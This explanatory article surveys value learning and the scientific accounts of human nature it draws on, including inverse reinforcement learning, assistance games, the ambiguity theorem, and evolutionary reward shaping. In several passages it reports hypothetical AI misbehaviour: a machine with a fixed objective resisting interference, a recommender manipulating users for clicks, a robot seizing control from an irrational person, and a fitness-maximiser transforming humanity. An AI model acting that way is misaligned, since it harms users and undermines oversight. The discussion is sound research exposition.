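# Scientific accounts of human nature as sources for AI value learning, and how far they can be relied on

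## What value learning is and why it needs an account of people

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value and act on what they infer. It is part of AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want. In most software, the programmer specifies the goal, such as checkmate in a chess engine. The designer of a value learner instead writes a procedure for inferring the goal from evidence about people, mainly what they do and say.

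A value learner cannot infer what people value from evidence of their behaviour alone. A person who eats cake at ten in the evening may love cake, or may have sworn that morning to give it up, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases. To infer the value from the act, the system needs an account of people, meaning some assumption about what values are and how they show in behaviour. Evolutionary biology, neuroscience and psychology all offer such accounts. A specification source is a body of theory or evidence from which a value learner takes its assumptions about human values.

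### The basic terms

Suppose a household robot shops and cooks for a woman who lives alone, and records what she eats. Her *policy* is the rule that specifies what she does in each state. For example, on a work night with both cake and soup in the kitchen, she eats the cake. The robot's policy covers what it buys, cooks and serves.

A *reward function* gives each state or action an immediate score. (Applied to a brain, the term means the disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad for learning.) Suppose that cake scores 3 for the woman and soup scores 2, and that cake costs her sleep, so that the next morning scores −2 after cake and 0 after soup. A *value function* gives the total future reward expected from a state, given how the agent will behave. For a state s and a policy π it is

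V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward at the next step and so on, E stands for the average over what may happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If tomorrow counts as much as tonight (γ = 1), the evening is worth 3 − 2 = 1 under a policy of eating cake and 2 under a policy of eating soup. If tomorrow counts for only four tenths as much, cake comes to 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and wins. Her tastes are the same in both cases.

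Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function behind it. To make that inference the robot needs a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how a person's values, together with their errors, produce their choices. In a robot that works with probabilities, the behaviour model enters through Bayes' rule:

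P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability the robot gave the reward function R before it saw anything, and P(behaviour | R) is the behaviour model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the robot's conclusions depend on its model of behaviour. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the woman cares more about cake than sleep, or the reverse. Under one model, she does what she cares about most on 95 evenings in 100. A single evening of cake then raises the probability that she puts cake first to 95%, and five such evenings make it practically certain. Another model allows for temptation. A woman who puts cake first still eats it on 95 evenings in 100, but one who would rather sleep gives in and eats it on 80. One evening of cake now raises the probability only to 54%, and five evenings raise it to 70%. The robot buys more cake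 if it uses the first model, but has good reason to ask her before shopping if it uses the second. The record of meals is the same in both cases, and researchers have proved that behaviour alone cannot settle which interpretation is right.

Designers also have to choose a *target*, the quantity that the learner should find and promote. It might be what the woman picks in the moment, or what she would pick after thinking it over. The calculations above don't determine which target to choose.

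### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out an influential programme for value learning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated it in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The programme has three principles. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out unsure what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell intends these principles as guidance for the people who design machines, not as lines of code.

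The alternative to value learning is to write the values down. Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for simulated chess, where the objective is complete. He argues that people are very unlikely to specify objectives completely and correctly in the wider world, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to protect it, for instance by acquiring resources or resisting interference. His present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can get more of them by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote as support, so the example illustrates the concern but is weak evidence for it.

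A list of values would also have to be written before the machine is used in a particular case. The right medical treatment, for example, depends on the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows these in advance. People may not be able to put their values into words either, but their behaviour still provides evidence of them.

The second principle matters only if the machine can learn more. If the household robot could never learn more about the woman, it might as well average its two guesses and pursue the average as a fixed goal. If it can learn more, it does better to ask her, or to hold off from steps that are hard to undo. Russell and his colleagues study this situation as an *assistance game*. The simplest version has two players, a human who knows the payoffs and a robot that has to maximise them without knowing them. IRL treats the human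 as acting as if unobserved. In an assistance game she knows that the robot is there and can teach it, for example by pushing the plate away where it can see. One result is that a robot that is uncertain about her preferences has no incentive to stop her from switching it off.

Russell notes that the proof that such a robot is of non-negative value to the human requires assumptions about the robot's prior, including which reward functions it covers. If the prior leaves out what the woman cares about, or the behaviour model is wrong about how she comes to eat cake, the robot may grow more certain of something false as it gathers evidence. The basic version also assumes that she knows her own preferences. Later versions relax this, and others allow for imperfect rationality, but each replaces one assumption about people with another, so a designer who gives up listing values still has to specify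 a theory of the person. Russell also lists open problems, including how to weigh the interests of several people and how to act for somebody whose preferences change.

### How developers give AI systems their values today

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, combine several methods. One is human comparison, in which a worker picks the better of two answers to the same request and the developer trains the model toward the kind of answer that workers pick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model includes an entry for preference data used during reinforcement learning. Developers also write down principles and train models toward them. Anthropic has a document that it calls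 a constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a target to train toward and evaluate against, with no single training method behind it. Models also generate feedback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses, and the company can train later versions on the results.

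Each method relies on an account of people. For human comparisons, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). This behaviour model treats a worker's errors as noise that shrinks as the gap in quality grows, so it cannot account for a worker who reliably prefers flattery to accuracy and would regret it on reflection.

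The account is looser in the written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated background standards, and also to the user's autonomy and wellbeing. If a user asks for cake late at night, the cake is an immediate desire, sleep may be part of their wellbeing, and autonomy is a reason to hand over the cake without a lecture. The model is left to weigh these considerations by judgment. Askell and colleagues define good values as care combined with practical wisdom, and they reject a fixed set of correct values. They also expect the model to reason with human concepts by default, because it was trained on human text. If they are right, much of such a system's working theory of human nature comes from ordinary writing, with whatever mixture of insight and folklore that writing contains.

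OpenAI holds that more intelligent models will still need a document like its Model Spec, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not. The survey is evidence about what people want from a chatbot, which is narrower than what they value.

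### An account that most papers leave unstated

The research literature is no more explicit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment to find out what each took human values to be. They started with four widely cited papers on training models from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators from the team then answered the same questions about each remaining paper.

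They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. While 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used utility maximisation (the assumption that a rational agent acts to maximise the expected total of a single quantity), and 91% did not identify whose values they were referring to.

The annotators often disagreed, and some of these figures are much more reliable than others. On whether a paper defines value, they agreed 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was low because most answers were "no". Two people who each said "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree on about 67% of them, so 75% is a modest improvement. The exact figure of 79% is therefore uncertain, but "no"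 is probably still the majority answer, because if both annotators gave it at that rate, they gave it together for roughly two thirds of the papers. Agreement was higher on the question of preferences or principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. It was only 51%, with a kappa of 0.13, on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treat them as fixed deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the rows of their table average about 70%. They say they do not claim to provide an objective survey.

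The sample is also limited by how its papers were chosen. They cite four starting points that all concern learning from human feedback, so they will naturally be full of preferences and utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising for this reason. The sample also ends in 2024, before the constitution and the Model Spec took their present form. It is good evidence about one influential line of work, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

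Some researchers leave the definition out on purpose. In the sample, Burns and colleagues assume that a model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophy of human values. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have fitted a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Both positions are reasonable for the papers' purposes. Smart and colleagues reply that anyone who optimises a model against preference data is treating values as individual, stable and reducible to one scale. This goes too far as a claim about what researchers believe, because an engineer can use comparisons as a convenient signal without holding any view about values. But it is hard to deny that the finished system treats values this way. For example, the household robot with the first behaviour model will keep buying cake whatever its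 designers think about temptation.

Three kinds of scientific account could replace the unstated one. Evolutionary accounts trace human motives to natural selection acting on our ancestors and to what people share with other animals. Neural accounts explain values in terms of the brain systems that handle reward, pleasure and learning. Psychological accounts draw on questionnaires and experiments that measure values and moral concerns directly. All three rest on published findings that may not hold up, and in 2017 AI safety researchers called for a programme to replicate the findings that value learning would depend on.

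Alignment researchers have so far drawn on these sciences only occasionally. Some of the papers in the review cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes a fixed set of basic values that he considers common to all cultures and that each person ranks by importance. Smart and colleagues doubt that such a list is enough. They argue that the field should turn to anthropology because values take their meaning from particular societies and situations. They also point out that resolving every conflict by rank in effect puts values back on a single scale.

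## Deciding what the scientific account is for

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person values. Their argument helps a designer decide what a scientific account of people has to do.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a best case in which the observer already knows the person's complete policy and how the world responds to each action. The observer can therefore predict her behaviour perfectly and would learn nothing from watching her further. Its remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function R and a behaviour model p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A split fits the person if p(R) = π.

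Take a man who chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always picks tea. At least three splits fit him:

| Split | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Behaviour model | What a robot that promotes R would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes tea and maximises | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| He dislikes tea and minimises | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| He has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

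Another year of mornings would not help, because all three splits predict tea every time.

The man with no preferences shows why the problem is general. His behaviour model ignores the reward function, so the zeros in his row could be any other numbers. He might love coffee or hate both drinks. Likewise, any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is a behaviour model that returns that policy regardless of the rewards. This is the first theorem in the paper, which calls the proof trivial.

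The robot cannot guarantee low regret by playing safe either. Its regret is the value it could have achieved for the man minus the value it did achieve, V*_R − V^π_R, where π is now the robot's policy. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If the robot serves tea to a man who scores coffee at 1 and tea at −1, its regret is 2, the worst possible. Choosing the drink by coin toss limits the regret to 1, and no other policy gives a better guarantee. More generally, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

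Scientists often face data that fit many explanations, and they usually prefer the simplest. Occam's razor is the name for this preference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any split that fits can regenerate the policy, since one only has to apply p to R, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra symbols are enough to turn the policy into each of the following:

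- a behaviour model that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a behaviour model that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- the same maximising split with both signs reversed, so that the person minimises a reward of −1 for whatever she does.

These splits are degenerate, meaning they fit the behaviour without explaining it, and they are among the simplest available. The table of tea drinkers contains one of each. The maximising split is also the sensible one there, because nothing suggests that the man is making a mistake. But it goes wrong for people who do make mistakes, such as the woman who eats cake late at night and wishes she had gone to bed, because it counts every slice as exactly what she wanted.

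Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible split from its opposite. If −p is the behaviour model that does with R what p does with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the reversal adds only a few symbols. Even an observer that had found the right split could not use simplicity to rule out the possibility that a woman hates everything she seems to value and is systematically bad at avoiding it.

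### What the proof leaves open

The results about simplicity hold for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could rig a language so that the right answer can be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise long running times, and sketch a proof that the degenerate splits remain under these measures.

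They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible split is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three kinds of evidence. First, the sensible split has to contain a great deal of numerical detail about errors. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as an error. In one experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

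Critics reply that this shows only that the sensible split between wants and planning is complicated. The argument works only if that split is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, and human behaviour is complicated too. If brains produce behaviour from something like wants and faulty planning, the shortest program might contain the sensible split, and the degenerate splits would be slightly longer because they would be built from it. Critics add that the same reasoning would cast doubt on physics, because one could put everything that ever happens into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty.

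The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists mainly need correct predictions, which every split provides, while a value learner acts on the reward function. The critics' other point is stronger. A sensible split does specify how far the person falls short in each state, which should make it longer unless some short rule can compute her errors from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule or shown that there is none, so the conjecture remains open. The problem of the sign-reversed split does not depend on the conjecture, since the right split may not be the shorter of the two.

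A milder ambiguity arises even when the observer knows the behaviour model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for a person who chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. For any function Φ of the state, the rewards r(s, a) and r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) produce the same behaviour, where s′ is the next state. Observing people in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes can make this ambiguity harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that such data guarantEes a reward function that transfers to new environments, even if it is still not unique. More varied data would not help with the tea drinker, because his policy already covers every environment.

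What an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on the model of behaviour it assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action she prefers in each state, but generally nothing about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, it can bound the error in its estimate of her rewards. That assumption is unrealistic because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

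Asking people what they want does not escape the problem, because their answers are behaviour too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations, which it contrasts with interactive feedback. However, *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) points out that a machine could treat everything people write as acts to predict rather than information to believe, much as a listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. This includes psychology papers, so a machine needs some grasp of what a preference is before it can use them as evidence about preferences.

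Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough. A machine that is told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational works out the general categories, and can then learn from the whole literature. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for the examples to generalise. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and more like a preference than like other biases. Today's language models can name the textbook biases, which partly supports the optimistic scenario, but the failures he fears would occur outside the labelled examples.

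Looking at how a person's brain produces a choice could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls when she could have folded. She may want to win Bob's money and be judging his hand from the cards, or she may want to lose to him to flatter him and be judging it from his confident play. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If an observer could read the program Alice runs and found a step that computes the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, that would suggest she wants the money. This works only if the observer knows what each step represents, and the parts of a brain are not labelled with what they represent.

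Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest replacing simplicity with resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and computing power. On this view, mistakes come mostly from sensible shortcuts, and a mind that carefully works against its own preferences is very unlikely. They say this may avoid the ambiguity, but they do not prove it. If it does, it will be because the theory supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a premise, which observation cannot provide, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think a small set of such assumptions may be enough, since people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some.

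### Five jobs for an account

Designers can use a scientific account of human nature to check a value learner's result, set its starting estimate, provide a vocabulary of candidate values, model human behaviour, or define the learning target. A theory good enough for one of these uses may be dangerous in another, so designers should decide how they will use a theory before judging whether it is reliable enough.

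Checking the result demands the least of a scientific account. Suppose the household robot concludes that the woman does not care whether she is in pain. Almost any account of human nature contradicts this, so the robot should ask her. If the account is wrong about her, the only harm is an unnecessary question, as long as the robot asks instead of automatically correcting its conclusion. If the account misses a real error, she is no worse off than without the check, unless the robot's designers were less careful because they relied on it. The account only has to be right about large deviations, but it should be independent of whatever the designers used to build the model, or it will share the model's mistakes. The person can also check the result. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that explains in plain language what it thinks she prefers.

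A starting estimate, the prior in Bayes' rule, can be wrong and still do little lasting harm. Suppose a theory about our ancestors' need for sugar leads designers to start the robot at 90% confidence that the woman puts cake first. In fact she would rather sleep, but she gives in to cake on four evenings in five. If the robot's behaviour model allows for temptation at that rate, the odds that she puts cake first roughly halve with every five typical evenings. The robot's confidence falls to about 35% after twenty evenings and 6% after thirty-five. The account only has to be roughly right, as long as it doesn't give any real possibility a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. It must be more accurate when evidence is scarce or an early mistake is hard to undo.

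When an account supplies the vocabulary, it lists the things a person might value. *Robots That Know What to Ask* defines the reward as a weighted sum θ·φ, where φ measures the listed features of a situation and θ holds the weight the person gives each one. If the household robot's list covers taste, cost and sleep but omits eating with her sister, the robot cannot learn from any amount of data that the woman values those meals for the company. It may instead explain her choices by giving extra weight to taste. An unnecessary item does less harm because the robot can learn a weight near zero for it, though the data provide little evidence about features the woman attends to only loosely. Wide coverage therefore matters more than a correct theory of where the values come from. Designers must also be able to measure each item. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that judging whether an act is helpful,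 for example, takes more than reading off a feature, because it requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

More data does not correct errors in the behaviour model. Suppose the robot assumes that the woman does what she cares about most on 95 evenings in 100. Five typical evenings, four of cake and one of soup, multiply the odds in favour of cake by almost 7,000, and more evenings like these only make the robot surer of the wrong answer. Models that are only slightly wrong can also mislead. The account has to predict how these particular people go wrong in these particular situations, and a result about the average person may not be enough. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse remedy for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), influencing people to express their preferences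 in the way the model assumes.

If a behaviour model treats too few human choices as mistakes, a system that shows people manipulative advertisements will conclude from the sales that they love the products. If it treats too many as mistakes, the system will have grounds to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, because the formal setting they use has no way yet to express self-determination.

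An account that defines the target needs the most support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets, and reports that improving one notion of alignment can worsen another. If a designer picks the wrong target, better learning makes matters worse. For example, a robot whose target is whatever the woman picks in the moment will supply cake ever more efficiently, and nothing in its data will count as a failure. The quantity chosen as the target has to exist, be measurable and be worth promoting. Science can help with the first two requirements.

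### Testing a proposed target

Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, addresses the last requirement with a single test. He starts from the fact that people value things in several ways:

- by choosing them, or being disposed to
- by holding attitudes such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good
- through values that the brain assigns to actions and outcomes below the level of awareness
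- through dispositions to take pleasure in some stimuli or to treat them as rewards.

Any of these could be the target. Butlin's test is that a life scoring highly on a measure derived from the target must be good for the person living it. He uses a list from the philosophy of well-being as a guide to what a good life needs. The list includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement.

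Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, examines preference, the usual candidate for a definition of value, in more detail. In economics, a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns a choice. Economists can use it without considering the mental processes behind the choice, and Sotala attributes its faults as a definition of value to this omission. It cannot represent a drug addict who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it. It ignores experience, although wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain. It also cannot predict how values will change.

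One of his examples comes from an experiment with three-year-olds. A child points at one of two trays of treats and gets the treats on the other. Many children understand the rule and still point at the larger tray. Taken literally, their choices show a preference for fewer treats.

Sotala's last complaint is that preferences recorded without the reasons for them do not carry over to new situations. American law once gave landowners everything above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The people who changed the rule could draw on the reasons for it, and a record of preferences alone would not have helped them.

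He then proposes eight criteria for any account of human values:

| Group | Criterion | What the account has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Psychological realism | Fit what is known about human values and predict what typical people do |
| Correctness | Individual variation | Fit people far from the average, across cultures and kinds of mind |
| Correctness | Testability | Make specific predictions |
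| Correctness | Integration | Agree with neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and sociology |
| Usefulness | Coverage | Represent any value, including abstract or unusual ones |
| Usefulness | Conflict | Represent clashing values and desires about desires, and how people resolve them |
| Usefulness | Change | Represent how values develop, and predict it |
| Usefulness | New situations | Extend existing values to new circumstances |

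Sotala added the criteria after he had defined values, when an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper had no evaluation. He still gives his own definition modest scores. It relies on feelings attached to concepts, and he says it is not specific enough to yield new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also scores Eren Sezener's proposal to search for the simplest program that could produce a person's rewards. Sotala doubted that simplicity would narrow the search enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann gave good reasons for that doubt a year later.

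The experience machine shows how differently the two sets of tests work. In this thought experiment by Robert Nozick, a person can spend a whole life in a simulation that supplies any experiences they like. If the target is pleasure, life in the machine scores very highly, even though it contains the experiences of friendship and achievement without any actual friends or achievements. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good, and Butlin concludes that designers should be wary of targets on which it scores highly. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, would disagree. The test does not settle that dispute, so anyone who applies it has to bring a view of well-being.

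None of Sotala's criteria tests whether a life is good, so they give only indirect grounds for rejecting an account based on pleasure alone. If people refuse to enter the machine because they want real friends, such an account mispredicts their choice and leaves out something they value. For a population that entered gladly, the same account could meet all eight criteria and still leave Butlin's question unanswered.

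An addict may wish he did not want the drug. If the target is what he chooses, a life of plentiful drugs scores highly even though it is bad for him, so choice fails Butlin's test. It also fails Sotala's criterion on conflict, because a record of choices shows only the desire he acted on. Sotala's own definition does better, since it can represent the wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user or a good feeling about stopping.

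Representing the conflict between the addict's desires does not settle which one should take priority. Butlin's test favours the wish to quit because quitting is good for the addict, but this does not mean that desires about desires should always take priority. If a woman wishes that she never wanted to rest and works until she is ill, a target that put her higher-order desire first would fail the same test. A designer needs Sotala's tests to check whether an account can describe what is going on in a person, and Butlin's to check whether promoting what it describes would be good for that person.

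### From a description to a target

No finding turns a description of people into a target by itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The addict provides a short example:

1. He craves the drug strongly and gets little enjoyment from it.
2. What a person wants without liking should count for less.
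3. So the system should give his craving little weight.

Brain research could establish line 1. Line 3 does not follow without line 2, which no experiment can establish. Sotala adopts something close to line 2 and says he does so on intuition.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of Hume's point. However, part of the ambiguity they describe is factual, and science can reduce it. A finding about how the tea drinker's brain produces his choice might count against the idea that he picks tea by reflex and cares about nothing. The rest concerns what ought to count. A complete map of the addict's brain might show that one system drives the craving while another plans to quit, but it would still be an open question which of them a value learner should follow.

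*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to every method that trains AI on data about people. Records of choices, rankings and corrections describe what people did, and more records only add to the description. It argues that assuming a normative framework and using the data to estimate the quantities in it only relocates the gap, since assuming that values form a utility function is already a normative commitment. This is correct, but the objection is weaker than it seems. Any method has to make a normative assumption somewhere, and people can criticise and change one that a designer has written down. This is harder with the assumptions that Smart and colleagues describe, which developers make in passing when they choose training data or set up a model's architecture.

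Armstrong's later research agenda shows what written assumptions can look like. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises it, the method collects a person's simple comparisons, along with the person's mental picture of the situation. It then ranks preferences about preferences above ordinary ones and combines them all from the top down. This puts the addict's wish to be free of the craving above the craving itself. Armstrong did not get this rule from observation, and the woman who never wants to rest is a reason to question it. Combining the values of many people requires further choices of this kind. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an argument that aggregation can merely move normative choices elsewhere, for instance into the rule for adding preferences up.

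Naturalists in ethics reject the sharp division between facts and values that Hume's point seems to require. They hold that facts about what is good for people are natural facts. A claim such as "well-being is healthy human functioning" could then be true in the way that "water is H₂O" is true, which chemists discovered rather than deduced from the meaning of "water". Ordinary language gives naturalists some support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to thick concepts, such as health, beauty and humour, which both describe and evaluate. A doctor who calls a patient unhealthy reports facts and also gives a reason to act.

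If the naturalists are right, line 2 of the addict's argument may be a discoverable truth, but a designer still has to decide whether to accept it. Theories that identify well-being with pleasure, satisfied desires or healthy functioning all fit the same brain scans and questionnaires, yet they disagree about the experience machine. The naturalist reply helps most where such theories agree. Hardly anyone denies that untreated illness is usually bad for the person who has it, so a designer who treats medical findings as evidence about people's interests is making a small and widely shared assumption. The addict who wants to quit is close to this case. To judge what is good for someone who would gladly enter the experience machine, the designer needs a larger and more disputed assumption, and has to argue for it on grounds other than the science.

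## Using evolutionary accounts

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help their bearers leave descendants. Biologists call success at leaving descendants *fitness*. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the help an organism gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. An evolutionary account of values explains what people want by what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A designer who uses such an account has to distinguish fitness from the drives that selection produced, such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for children. Some of these drives come from emotion systems that people share with other mammals.

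What people want can differ from what increases their reproductive fitness. Selection favoured sexual desire because sex usually led to children, but couples who use contraception satisfy the desire without having children. A value learner whose target was fitness would treat this as an error, and might try to restrict access to contraception.

The example of sugar is easier to misread, because fitness can look like a sensible correction to appetite. Ancestors who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit when energy was scarce, and the same liking now leads people to eat more sugar than is good for them. Eating less sugar usually serves both fitness and the person's own interests, but only by coincidence. If the woman who eats cake at night is past childbearing and has no relatives to help, diabetes would barely reduce her fitness but would still ruin her health.

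Fitness also fails Butlin's test, because high fitness does not make a life good. A man who fathers 300 children through sperm donation has very high fitness but may be lonely and ill. RogerDearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, gives a more extreme example in *Constitutional AI Alignment* (May 2026). An AI that maximised human fitness might turn people into bacteria, because the same resources would support vastly more bacteria. The post concludes that an AI should serve the aims that evolution gave people rather than maximise their fitness.

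### How selection shapes a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the relation between fitness and drives precise. They treat an animal as a reinforcement learner born with a reward function, and look for the reward function that would leave such animals with the highest fitness on average. In slightly simplified notation, the optimal reward function for a learner A is

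r* = argmax_r E[F(h)], with e drawn from P and h from the life of A with reward r in e

Here P is the range of environments the animal might be born into, e is one of them, h is the complete history of the animal's life there, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The animal learns from r alone and never sees F.

In their main simulation, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. Each meal adds one to fitness. The boxes' corners vary from life to life, but the rules about boxes and food stay the same. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location.

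In one version, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Nothing the agent did in this "childhood" could raise its fitness at the time. The best reward function still made opening boxes mildly attractive. A hungry agent received a reward of −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so it spent its childhood learning where the boxes were and how to open them. When food appeared, it could already eat at close to its full rate. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food, and it finished with lower fitness. Too much interest in the boxes also lowered fitness, since some reward functions produced agents that opened them even more often and did not take the time to eat.

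A second simulation placed food in one corner and water in another. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best eating-only reward also penalised thirst. The ideal penalty was about 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents kept their thirst down but ate too rarely.

An agent that learned instantly would not need a substitute reward. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* suggests that one may be particularly useful when environments vary, when they change over time, and when lives are short. Human ancestors faced all three conditions.

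The simulations show that selection could produce a reward for play, but not that it did. The programs searched a fixed list of reward functions, and nothing in them reproduced. Animal experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the work, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which monkeys spent hours on mechanical puzzles for no food and hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating. Animals soon lose interest in a signal that no longer predicts food, but they stay interested in chances to explore, which suggests that this interest is inborn.

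The first use of this work is to help choose a value learner's vocabulary, the list of things a person might value. That list should include play, curiosity and skill, even when they serve no further purpose. The formula also limits what an evolutionary account can cover. Selection works on the reward function, which captures what stays the same across environments, while each individual learns a value function for its own environment. Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, so on that definition evolution explains only where a person's values started.

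Natural selection does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour. An animal that maximises a reward behaves the same way as one that minimises the negative of that reward, and because fitness depends only on behaviour, the two are equally fit. Singh and his colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying in advance how the agent learns from reward. To apply their reasoning to people, a designer needs independent evidence of how they learn.

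### A proposal to define values by their origin

RogerDearnaley argued for basing value learning on evolution in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 December 2025. Dearnaley imagines AI systems that already want to learn human values and ask what "human values" means. A long-standing answer is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley objects that nobody can be sure this process would converge on a single answer.

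The post proposes that human values are people's evolved adaptations for preferring some outcomes over others. Some of these serve the individual and close kin, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to other people. The post also includes simpler preferences for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F.

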